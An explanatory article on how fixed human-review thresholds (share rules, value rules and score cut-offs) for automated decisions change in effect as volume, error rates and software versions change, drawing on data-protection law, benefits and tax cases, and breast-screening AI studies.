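# Keeping fixed human-review thresholds meaningful as automated systems change

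## What is a human-review threshold, and which rules set one?

A human-review threshold is a number in a rule that determines which decisions, or how many, a person must check before or after they take effect. Public agencies, banks, hospitals and online platforms use software to make or prepare very large numbers of decisions about people, and many of them keep some human checking as a safeguard. Staff cannot check everything, so someone has to choose a threshold, such as one case in ten or every payment above a certain sum. The threshold often stays the same for years while the software changes, the caseload grows or shrinks and money loses value, so the rule may end up having effects that its writers never intended.

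### Where a person comes into a decision

When someone claims a means-tested benefit, a program may compare their declared income with official records, apply the eligibility rules and produce an award or a refusal. A caseworker could review the claim before any money or refusal letter goes out. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats this as the most consequential moment for human oversight. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) explains that an operator who steps in then can still stop a bad result before it harms anyone. However, the review delays every claimant in the queue, including those whose claims the program got right.

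The caseworker could instead review claims after the agency has paid or refused them. Claimants don't have to wait for the review, and it can still reveal a fault that affects thousands of cases. But by then a wrongly refused claimant may have gone weeks without money, and the agency has to recover any overpayment from someone who has probably spent it.

Or the caseworker might see the claim only if the claimant appeals. This costs the agency least but is a poor way to find errors, because overpaid claimants have little reason to complain and those wrongly refused may not know they can appeal. In a 2026 Dutch survey reported by the trade publication PPC Land, almost 40% of residents did not know they could ask for a person to step in when software makes a decision about them.

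The EDPS recommends that the program pass hard benefit claims to a person, for example when income records conflict with the declared income. It also warns that a program with no explicit mechanism for handing over a case may continue processing it, even when the program's own uncertainty is high. Someone therefore has to write the condition for the handover, often as a number.

### Share rules, value rules and score cut-offs

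A *share rule* requires that a person check a set percentage of decisions. United States law, for instance, makes laboratories re-examine at least 10% of the cervical slides that a first screener has read as negative. (The first screener there is usually a human being, so this is a check by one person on another.)

A *value rule* requires a check on every decision above a set amount of money. For example, American banking regulators require a licensed or certified appraiser to value the property securing many home loans of more than $400,000, but let banks use a simpler evaluation for loans at or below that amount.

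A *score cut-off* is a threshold on a program's own output score that determines which cases go to a person. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

A reader who knows nothing about the software can understand a percentage or a sum of money, but would need to know how the developer built the scale to understand a score of 10.

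### Counting errors

The *error rate*, the share of all decisions that are wrong before any human check, is one of a few quantities needed to judge any of these rules. If the benefits program decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 400 wrong, its error rate is 4%.

A program can make two kinds of error, and their names depend on what it is looking for. If it looks for claims to refuse, a *false positive* is an eligible claimant whom it marks for refusal, and a *false negative* is an ineligible claim that it lets through. Cervical screening looks for abnormal cells, so a false negative is a slide with abnormal cells that the screener passed as normal. The American 10% rule covers only slides read as negative, so it can find missed disease but not false alarms. A single error rate doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, although they seldom do equal harm.

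The *catch rate* belongs to the reviewer. It is the share of wrong decisions put before a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. *Escaped errors* are the wrong decisions that take effect because nobody checked them or because the reviewer missed them. Suppose the agency picks 10% of its 10,000 claims at random. The reviewers see 1,000 claims, of which about 40 are wrong. With a catch rate of 75% they correct 30, and 370 errors escape. In general, for cases picked at random,

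escaped errors = N × e × (1 − s × c),

where N is the number of decisions, e the error rate, s the share that a person checks and c the catch rate. The formula assumes that reviewers never turn a right decision into a wrong one, which is generous to them.

A share rule can do little alone. Even a perfect reviewer who sees a random tenth of the claims leaves about nine-tenths of the errors in place. Agencies therefore often use *targeted selection*, which means choosing for review the cases thought most likely to be wrong. If the 1,000 reviewed claims contain 200 of the 400 errors, reviewers who catch three-quarters of the errors they see correct 150 and leave 250. But the error rate among targeted claims overstates the rate for the whole program. In this example it is 20%, five times the true rate of 4%. To estimate the true rate, the agency needs a *random audit sample*, meaning cases drawn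 by chance, with known probabilities, from all the decisions.

### Article 22 and the Uber fine

Most general laws on automated decisions set no numerical human-review threshold. Their only test is whether the human involvement is real.

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

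The test applies to each decision separately, so following a share rule does not make the unreviewed decisions lawful. If a company's staff check a tenth of its significant refusals, software alone has still issued the other nine-tenths, and those refusals still need to fall under one of the exceptions.

In the largest recent case under the article, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026. According to the AP's statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, Uber made fully automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts, temporarily for suspected fraud or customer ratings below a certain level, and permanently for persistently low ratings. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022, and the AP says that Uber has since stopped it. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case because 171 French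 drivers had started it. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the ground for the finding as "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

Uber's system contained thresholds, such as the one that switched off a driver's account when their rating fell too low. It would have been a human-review threshold if it had instead sent the driver's file to an employee with power to decide, and the legal question would have been different. PPC Land quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have looked at these decisions first. The AP found that there were no human reviews, so it did not need to decide how many would have been enough.

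Uber has appealed. It says it never automated permanent deactivation, and it calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected: 126 in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The first point is central because, years after the event, the regulator and Uber disagree about whether people took part in a whole class of decisions.

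Having a human reviewer on paper does not settle the question either. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a separate case brought by drivers. Uber argued that it had a "human in the loop", but the court found on the facts that the reviews were only a symbolic act (Eurofound, 2023). The AP's draft guidance of March 2025 similarly requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the program and to use it when a case warrants it.

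The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes a program that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the program's recommendation. Some researchers call this arrangement "quasi-automation". The EDPS suggests that an organisation treat a program as if it were operating on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

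Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, to turn it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would state that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even where a human could have made the decision. This was still a proposal in August 2026.

### The newer rules in the UK, California and Colorado

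The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with provisions that came into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involved no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging that must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Organisations may make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The benefit claimant is therefore guaranteed human involvement after the decision rather than before it.

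In its guidance *Human review*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office says reviewers need training, independence, suitable qualifications and a "manageable caseload", but it does not say how many cases a day are manageable. The guidance still cites the old Article 22.

California instead requires human review before the decision, and for a narrower class of decisions. Senate Bill 947, signed on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027, covers employers who use an automated system to help discipline or dismiss staff. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on such a system for these decisions. An employer who relies on one *primarily* must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate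 the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. In court, the employer must show either that the system was not the primary basis for the decision or that the review met the statute's requirements. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

California also has privacy regulations on automated decisions. They take effect on 1 January 2027 and apply to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that, to meet the regulations' test of human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. A business that meets the test has not "substantially replaced" human decision-making, so its tool falls outside the definition that triggers the regulations.

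Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 takes effect on the same day. It covers technology that materially influences decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and public benefits. The human review it guarantees comes after the decision. A person who suffers an adverse outcome may request meaningful human review and reconsideration, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) says the reviewer must have training for the task and authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must consider the relevant available evidence and not simply default to the program's output. The organisation must do all this only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable", which the Act does not define.

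The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the central provision. If a program produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the employer looks at it before or while deciding, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the expertise, the authority and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. An employer can probably show this if the hiring manager interviewed every candidate and read their work samples, but cannot if the manager hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

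Evidence that the employer has sometimes overruled the program also counts. This is a sensible sign of independence today, but an honest reviewer will disagree less often with a more accurate program.

The rules do set deadlines for the review that a rejected candidate can request. The employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, but the rules don't specify how long the reviewer must spend on the case. As of early December 2026, the rules were not yet final, and a court order had paused enforcement until two weeks after a ruling in a challenge by the AI company xAI.

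### Where the numbers are, and why anyone wants them

Numbers appear mainly in two other places, the laws of particular sectors and organisations' internal policies. The sector laws include the one on cervical slides, the American requirement that officials review half of certain disability awards, and the European limits above which a customer must normally confirm a card payment. For internal policies, the ICO, for example, expects an organisation that tests its system through human review to document its sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and error tolerance, but lets the organisation choose the figures. Two councils running the same benefits program could therefore check 1% and 20% of its decisions and both meet the ICO's documentation expectations.

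Numeric rules are easier for an inspector to enforce. The inspector can check a share rule by counting decisions and reviews, but enforcing Colorado's standard requires knowing what else the reviewer read, how much time they had and whether they were free to disagree. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, doubts that many hiring teams could prove such things today. Breaches of a numeric rule are also hard to dispute. Uber and the AP can dispute whether human involvement existed, and lawyers will dispute what is commercially reasonable, but a laboratory that re-examined 8% of its negative slides has clearly broken a 10% rule.

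The same feature protects the reviewers' budget. A manager who is short of staff can let a "manageable caseload" grow gradually, with no clear point at which the organisation stopped complying, whereas cutting a required 10% to 8% leaves a record.

An inspector can easily count reviews, but a share rule fixes only s in the formula above and does not set c, the catch rate. A laboratory that re-examines its full tenth complies with that requirement whether the second reader finds most of the missed abnormalities or none of them.

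## How does a fixed threshold change its effect when volume and error rates change?

A rule that people must review a fixed share of decisions doesn't fix the number of decisions or the program's error rate. The two often change together, because an organisation that buys a more accurate program tends to give it more work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the pressure behind this. The cost of automating a task is falling faster than the cost of having a person check the result, so organisations have a growing incentive to use unchecked output.

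### A share rule before and after an upgrade

The formula for escaped errors given earlier works only for cases picked at random. A more general version is

escaped errors = N × e × (1 − q × c),

where q is the share of all the errors that fall in the reviewed cases. N is still the number of decisions, e the error rate and c the catch rate. If staff pick cases at random, a tenth of the decisions will contain about a tenth of the errors, so q equals the reviewed share.

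Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year with an error rate of 2%, and the law requires staff to review a random 10%. The agency makes 20,000 errors. Reviewers see 100,000 decisions, which contain about 2,000 of those errors. If they catch 80% of the errors they see, they correct 1,600 and leave the other 18,400 uncorrected.

The agency then installs a better version. The error rate halves to 1%, but the new version can handle claims the old one could not, and volume triples to 3,000,000. The program now makes 30,000 errors. Reviewers see 300,000 decisions containing about 3,000 errors and correct 2,400, so 27,600 go uncorrected.

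The agency has kept the same rule, its program's error rate has halved, and its staff do three times as many reviews, yet 50% more wrong decisions take effect. With a fixed share of cases reviewed and a steady catch rate, escaped errors are proportional to N × e, and here N tripled while e only halved. Reviewers also now find 0.8 errors per 100 cases they review, down from 1.6.

To bring escaped errors back to 18,400, the agency would need to review a share q of decisions such that 30,000 × (1 − 0.8q) = 18,400. This gives q ≈ 0.483, or about 1.45 million decisions a year, 14.5 times the original workload. If volume kept growing, even full review would eventually let more than 18,400 errors through, because reviewers miss a fifth of the errors in the decisions they check. At a 1% error rate, that would happen above 9.2 million decisions a year.

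A claimant should prefer the upgraded system, because the chance that any one decision is wrong and stays wrong fell from 1.84% to 0.92%. But an ombudsman who handles the complaints can expect 50% more of them. The 10% figure doesn't show whether the people who wrote the rule cared about the risk to each claimant or the number of complaints.

Reviewing a fixed share of cases also makes a problem less likely to be noticed when volume is low. Plant-health inspectors face this when they look for pests in shipments of fruit or timber. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) warns that checking a fixed proportion, such as 2%, gives inconsistent results when shipments vary in size. Suppose that 5% of the items in every shipment are infested and an inspector who looks at an infested item spots the pest 80% of the time. Checking 2% of a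 shipment of 10,000 items is almost certain to reveal the infestation. In a shipment of 1,000 the chance is about 56%, and in a shipment of 100, where the inspector looks at two items, it is about 8%. Similarly, a small council that reviews the same share of benefit decisions as a large one is much less likely to discover a fault in its program.

### What targeted selection changes

With targeted selection, q can be much larger than the reviewed share. If the agency's staff can pick 10% of cases that together contain half the errors, 12,000 errors escape before the upgrade and 18,000 after it. They could therefore keep the number of errors that escape after the upgrade below the original 18,400 without reviewing more than 10% of cases.

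They would also benefit most from their first reviews. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that, for a given number of reviews, the best policy is to review the cases where doing so would reduce expected losses the most, and that returns then diminish. Raising the share of cases reviewed from 10% to 20% therefore achieves less than raising it from zero to 10%.

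In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) used state auditors' records of real cases to simulate two ways of reviewing cases before payment in SNAP, the American food benefits programme. In the first, a statistical model ranked cases by risk and reviewers searched the riskiest for mistakes. The second added AI flags that pointed to a specific suspected error, such as a wage that didn't match the pay stub. In the median state, getting payment errors below a federal limit of 6% would have cost about seven times as much with risk scores alone as with scores and flags together.

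Part of that gap comes from the study's assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. The flags were also simulated, so the study doesn't show that a language model could produce flags this reliable. The combined method was still cheaper in most states when Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions.

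The simulation also shows a limit to q. In Massachusetts, reviewers who checked every AI flag could not get below 6%, because a program that reads the case file cannot flag income the applicant never disclosed.

Targeting can also get worse even if no one changes the selection method. An upgrade may mostly remove the errors that the method was good at finding and leave the obscure ones. If the selected tenth then contains only 20% of the errors instead of half, 25,200 errors escape in the example above, more than twice as many as before the upgrade.

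### A value rule and its break-even point

A value rule can be justified by comparing what a review costs with what it saves. Let k be the cost of a review and let s, from here on, be the share of a decision's value that is lost if the decision is wrong. A payment worth V has a probability e of being wrong, and the reviewer catches the error with probability c, which saves V × s. The average saving is therefore V × e × c × s. A review pays for itself if this is more than k, which is true for every payment above

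V = k / (e × c × s).

The idea is old in manufacturing. According to Baudin (2017), the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming published a simple version in 1986. His rule was to inspect every part if the defective fraction exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one, and otherwise to inspect none.

Suppose a review costs $20, reviewers catch 80% of errors, and an error loses the whole payment. At an error rate of 1%, a review breaks even on a payment of $2,500, so a finance department sets its threshold there and never revises it. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the break-even value rises to $25,000. Reviewing a $2,500 payment then saves only $2 on average, and the department loses money on average when it reviews any payment under $25,000. If the error rate instead doubles to 2%, the break-even value falls to $1,250, and payments between $1,250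 and $2,500 go unchecked although reviewing them would save more than it costs.

The break-even value in this formula does not depend on volume, because tripling the number of payments would triple both the reviews and the savings. A value rule can therefore remain economically sound while the number of errors below the threshold grows.

The calculation depends most of all on the assumption that errors are equally likely at every value. Suppose the program makes almost no mistakes on small routine payments but gets 1% of those above $10,000 wrong, because large payments tend to involve unusual contracts. Its overall error rate might still be 0.1%, and a manager who used that average would set the threshold at $25,000, even though every payment above $10,000 would be worth reviewing. The formula also uses the same cost for every review, although a large case may take longer to check. A family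 wrongly refused a $300 benefit might lose its tenancy, and the formula leaves out such non-financial harm.

Like the formula for escaped errors, c assumes that reviewers correct a constant fraction of errors and never add any. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a similar break-even condition, but uses the probability that a case is still wrong after review, which can include reviewers' own mistakes. At a 1% error rate, a catch rate of 80% leaves 0.2% of cases wrong, so both versions give a threshold of $2,500. But if reviewers leave 0.2% of cases wrong however good the program is, then at an error rate of 0.1% they add more errors than they correct, and no payment is large enough to justify a review. The same improvement in the software could raise the right threshold tenfold or remove the financial case for review. An agency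 can't tell which unless it measures how often reviewers change correct decisions to wrong ones, as well as how often they fix wrong ones.

When staff choose cases by how likely they are to contain errors, e in the formula should be the error rate among the chosen cases. Chohlas-Wood puts reviewers' labour at $40 an hour, so a five-minute check costs about $3.33. If 80% of flags point to real errors and reviewers correct 80% of those, a check pays for itself when correcting the error saves more than about $5. In the 2024 fiscal year, a wrong SNAP payment counted as an error only if it was off by more than $56, so checking a flag for an error of that size would easily be worth the cost.

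Inflation also changes the break-even value. If wages and prices rise by 30%, a threshold of $2,500 should rise to $3,250. If it stays at $2,500, it will cover payments that are smaller in real terms.

### Errors that change in kind

Losses can rise even as the error rate falls if the remaining errors cost more. Lonkar writes about software that reads invoices and bank statements, whose developers often report the share of characters or words it gets wrong. A misread letter in ordinary text usually does no harm, but misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 could lead a company to pay ten times what it owes. An upgrade that removed thousands of spelling mistakes but added a few misplaced decimal points would lower the reported error rate, yet could increase losses.

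If the program makes the opposite mistake and reads a $12,500 invoice as $1,250, the invoice falls below the value rule's $2,500 threshold and no one looks at it.

A threshold's effect also depends on whether errors are independent or share one cause. A program that makes 30,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong over 100 days might make 300 unrelated errors every day, or none for 99 days and then 30,000 on the last day after a faulty update. The formula gives the same number of escaped errors for both. In practice, reviewers who see cases before they take effect would probably notice the faulty update within an hour and could stop the program before it harmed most of the people affected. If they review a month later, all 30,000 wrong decisions will already have taken effect.

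HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, had this kind of problem when it looked for people still claiming Child Benefit after moving abroad. HMRC matched its records with airline data, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that a person was still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then suspended payments to 3,656 claimants.

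In the rollout from August 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, more than six times the number of suspensions in the pilot. It could not get the experienced staff it had planned to use and judged the payroll check too complicated for temporary staff, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Many of the mistakes came from incomplete travel data. People who flew out of Northern Ireland but came back through Ireland and crossed the land border appeared never to have returned. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* reports that over 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning.

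The auditors estimate that HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated as ineligible, down from 54% in the pilot. They caution that the two stages are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone. The case shows that an early check which works for a few thousand cases can disappear when volume grows and skilled reviewers are scarce. It isn't an example of a threshold becoming outdated, because no law fixed the share of matches that staff had to check.

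Errors with a common cause can also escape targeted selection. An agency might run two programs and send a case to a person only when they disagree, but this misses the cases where both make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when language models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. Upgrading both programs could therefore reduce both e and q, leaving fewer errors but sending a smaller share of them to a reviewer.

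### What counts as one decision

A threshold's effect also changes when an organisation changes what it counts. The plant-health standard calls for inspectors to define their sampling units consistently, whether a unit is a single fruit or a whole carton. Consistency is harder with software because a program can bundle many actions together or split a large one.

Suppose a benefits program used to issue separate decisions on eligibility, housing costs and deductions, and now combines them in one award. Three million decisions become one million, so a rule that humans review 10% of decisions requires 100,000 reviews instead of 300,000. If each part is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 3% of awards contain at least one error, so the recorded error rate roughly triples even though the program is no less accurate. Splitting has a more obvious effect on a rule based on value.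 If a $30,000 payment is split into fifteen payments of $2,000, none of them exceeds a $2,500 review threshold.

TikTok's reports on content moderation in the EU show how large such changes can be. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports about 27.8 million removals in the first half of that year. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives a total of about 112 million for the second half, but that total included comments for the first time. TikTok may well have removed more material, but the two totals don't show how much of the increase came from counting comments. TikTok has no rule requiring review of a fixed share of these removals. If it had to review 1% of them, the number of required reviews would have risen from 278,000 to over 1.1 million in six months, and reviewers could have met much of the requirement by checking comments.

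The second-half figures also show that a high accuracy rate can leave many errors. TikTok said that automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions were confirmed as correct. If that rate held for all the automated removals, about 2.5 million were mistakes. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, reports that the number of human moderators for the region fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026.

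### What a rule could hold constant

A rule-maker who expects volume and accuracy to change has to decide what the rule should hold constant. It could be the share of decisions reviewed, the number of errors that escape review, the expected loss from those errors, the reviewers' workload, or the chance that any one decision is wrong and never corrected.

The table applies each choice to the agency from the first example after its upgrade, when it makes 3,000,000 decisions with a 1% error rate. Selection is random and the catch rate stays at 80%. To include expected loss, suppose the average error cost $50 before the upgrade and costs $100 after it.

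| Held constant | Reviews | Share reviewed | Escaped errors | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Before the upgrade* | 100,000 | 10% | 18,400 | $920,000 |
| Reviewed share | 300,000 | 10% | 27,600 | $2,760,000 |
| Reviewer workload | 100,000 | 3.3% | 29,200 | $2,920,000 |
| Escaped errors | 1,450,000 | 48.3% | 18,400 | $1,840,000 |
| Expected loss | 2,600,000 | 86.7% | 9,200 | $920,000 |
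| Chance of an uncorrected error (at most 1.84%) | 0 | 0% | 30,000 | $3,000,000 |

For the same program and caseload, the number of reviews ranges from zero to 2.6 million, depending on the rule. The last rule can be met with no reviews because the new program's error rate is already below 1.84% without them.

Some existing rules fix an outcome and leave the amount of review open. From October 2027, American states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of benefit costs themselves. The rate is overpayments plus underpayments as a percentage of benefits issued, so the law limits the rate of loss and lets each state decide how many cases to check. The total loss can still grow with spending, and even a low rate can amount to a large sum. HMRC's estimated overpayment rate for Child Benefit in 2024–25 was 2.0%, which came to £270 million.

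Factories can limit the share of defective goods they ship by inspecting a sample from each batch. If inspectors find too many bad items, they check the whole batch and replace the defective ones. According to the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, the share of defective goods that get through rises as incoming quality worsens, reaches a maximum, and then falls because inspectors are checking most batches in full. A rule that simply sends a fixed share of a program's output to review has no such maximum, so if the program makes five times as many errors, five times as many get through.

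A limit like this makes the workload unpredictable, and reviewers' time is often the hardest thing to increase. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models what happens when that time can't increase. In its worked example, automatic tests cover a fifth of the output and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. When output doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 40%.

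Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model human review as a queue. The average wait depends on ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the reviewers' capacity in use. This factor is 4 when ρ is 80% and 19 when ρ is 95%, and the queue grows without limit once work arrives as fast as reviewers can do it. In the model, the efficient response to congestion is to check only riskier cases and spend less effort on each one. Under a share rule, staff can't check fewer cases because they must still review their 10%. They can only save time by checking each case less carefully, which lowers the catch rate even though the agency still complies with the rule.

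Better targeting can ease the conflict. To hold reviews at 100,000 and escaped errors at 18,400 in the example, staff would have to find 48% of the errors in 3.3% of the cases. About one in seven of the cases they reviewed would be wrong, compared with one in a hundred overall. An agency can use its own data to check whether this is possible. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows how to plot the best performance a program and its reviewers can reach together at each level of review capacity.

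If no arrangement meets every limit, the agency has to drop a limit or stop the program from deciding alone. Lonkar prefers the second option. An organisation should set its maximum error rates and review capacity before testing the software, and if no cut-off satisfies them all, the software should not process cases without a person.

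## What happens to a fixed score cut-off when the software is updated?

A workable cut-off is specific to one version of a program, used with certain equipment on a certain population. If any of these changes, the same cut-off can send a very different set of cases to human reviewers. The best evidence comes from breast screening, because hospitals keep old mammograms and eventually learn which women had cancer. Researchers can therefore run a program on past cases and count its mistakes.

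### Why a score is not a fixed unit

A software update may change what a score of 0.8 means, because the program itself produces the scale, whereas a payment of $2,500 remains the same amount. A score of 0.8 also need not mean an 80% chance of cancer or fraud, even though many programs output numbers between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities.

Suppose a new version outputs the square root of the old version's score, so a case that used to score 0.36 now scores 0.6. The cases stay in the same order, so the new version separates risky cases from safe ones just as well as the old one. But if the cut-off stays at 0.6, every case that used to score between 0.36 and 0.6 now also goes to human review.

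The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, can't reveal this. It is the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a mammogram from a woman with cancer, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is identical for the two versions in this example, and a supplier can truthfully report an unchanged AUC for an update that doubles a hospital's reviews.

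The share of cases that a cut-off sends to a person is

referred share = p × h + (1 − p) × f,

where p is the share of cases that are truly positive, h is the share of positive cases that reach the cut-off, and f is the share of negative cases that reach it. A new version of the program changes h and f. New input equipment can change them too, even if nobody touches the program. A new population changes p, and often h and f as well.

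In breast screening p is about 1%, so nearly all the women above the cut-off are healthy and the referred share is almost no guide to h. A hospital can see within days that referrals have doubled, but it may need years to learn how many cancers the program missed.

### The Aberdeen mammograms

Researchers in Aberdeen measured such a shift using the mammograms of 55,916 women screened by NHS Grampian, the local health service, between April 2016 and March 2019. They ran a commercial program called Mia, which gives each examination a score from 0 to 1. Mia recommends recalling a woman for more tests if the score is at least 0.1117, a cut-off that its supplier, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had preset. Human readers had already given these women their results, so the study did not affect their care.

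Kheiron, Mia's supplier, used part of the data to work out a new cut-off, and the researchers compared the old and new settings on the other 45,444 examinations. With the preset cut-off, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia ranked cases well, with an AUC of 0.95, and flagged 298 of the 303 cancers that the service had found, but the preset cut-off was wrong for Grampian's machines. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several makes of equipment, including an older Hologic model, but had not evaluated it on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines that Grampian used.

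The supplier's first replacement was a single cut-off of 0.2938. When the researchers plotted Mia's recalls with this cut-off month by month, the rate jumped on four of the five machines, on different dates. Data stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the mammography machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8, while Mia itself stayed the same. Mia's monthly recall rate roughly tripled, from between 8.3% and 13.2% of women before the upgrades to between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards.

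The first human reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrades and from 2.5% to 7.9% after them, so the readers' results did not show that the images had changed. Other work also suggests that programs are more sensitive than people to changes in the images. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists*, Sarah Verboom and colleagues simulated five common image faults on 80 mammograms and found that these reduced the programs' performance more than the radiologists'.

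Kheiron then calculated separate cut-offs for the two versions of the machine software, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. These lowered Mia's recall rate to 13.0% and the number of cancers it flagged from 298 to 277. They also avoided 16,012 false alarms, about 760 for each cancer no longer flagged. The first human reader had found 261 of the cancers while recalling 5.4% of the women. The UK regards a recall rate below 9% as acceptable, so even after recalibration Mia would have needed human readers to filter its recommendations.

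This result comes from one product at one screening centre, and the size of the increase may not carry over to others. But it shows that a scoring program's referrals can triple even when the hospital hasn't changed the program.

### A new version of the same program

A program update may barely change the share of cases referred but still change which cases are referred. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, scored the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations with versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara. The MASAI trial also used Transpara, and sent only mammograms that scored 10 to two radiologists.

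Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 11,963 examinations and version 2.1 gave it to 12,605, about 5% more. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the newer version gave a 10 to 689, up from 642. But 11 cancers that had scored 10 with the old version no longer did.

Of 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening round and the next, 90 scored 10 with the old version and 89 with the new one. Between versions, 23 of the cancers moved up to a score of 10 and 24 moved down from it, a change that a hospital comparing only the totals would miss. Under the MASAI rule, an upgrade would have given 23 of these women a second radiologist and taken one away from 24 others.

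Some updates change very little. Researchers in the UK ran two consecutive versions of another program, Lunit Insight MMG, on 600 cases from PERFORMS, a scheme that tests human mammogram readers every year. The AUC was 0.93 for the older version and 0.94 for the newer one, which was not a statistically significant difference. The share of normal cases that the program correctly passed rose from 87.4% to 88.2%, compared with an average of 79.0% for human readers. A test like this is quick because the organisers already know the right answers. However, the PERFORMS sets contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and the images don't come from a clinic's own machines, so the clinic can't use the results to work out how many cases it would have to review after the update.

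The cut-off in such a test may also depend on the human readers it uses for comparison. In a study of Lunit version 1.1.7.1 reported by AuntMinnie, the cut-off was 2.91 because that value matched the average reader's rate of correctly passing normal cases. A more cautious group of readers would have produced a different cut-off for the same software.

Regulators' tests also may not show whether a cut-off will refer the same share of patients after an update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared version 1.1.10 of the Lunit program in April 2026. Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT MMG (v1.1.10)* (2026), a copy of the public record, lists the acceptance criterion as an AUC above 0.903, and the program achieved 0.9104 on 2,412 American mammograms. A hospital can infer from this that the new version ranks cases well, but not that its existing cut-off will refer the same share of women as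 before.

### What happened in live use

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammogram program at two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024. The program scored 9,266 cases as they came in, without affecting the women's care. The researchers had set its first cut-offs using historical cases, mostly from 2016. They wanted its recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's.

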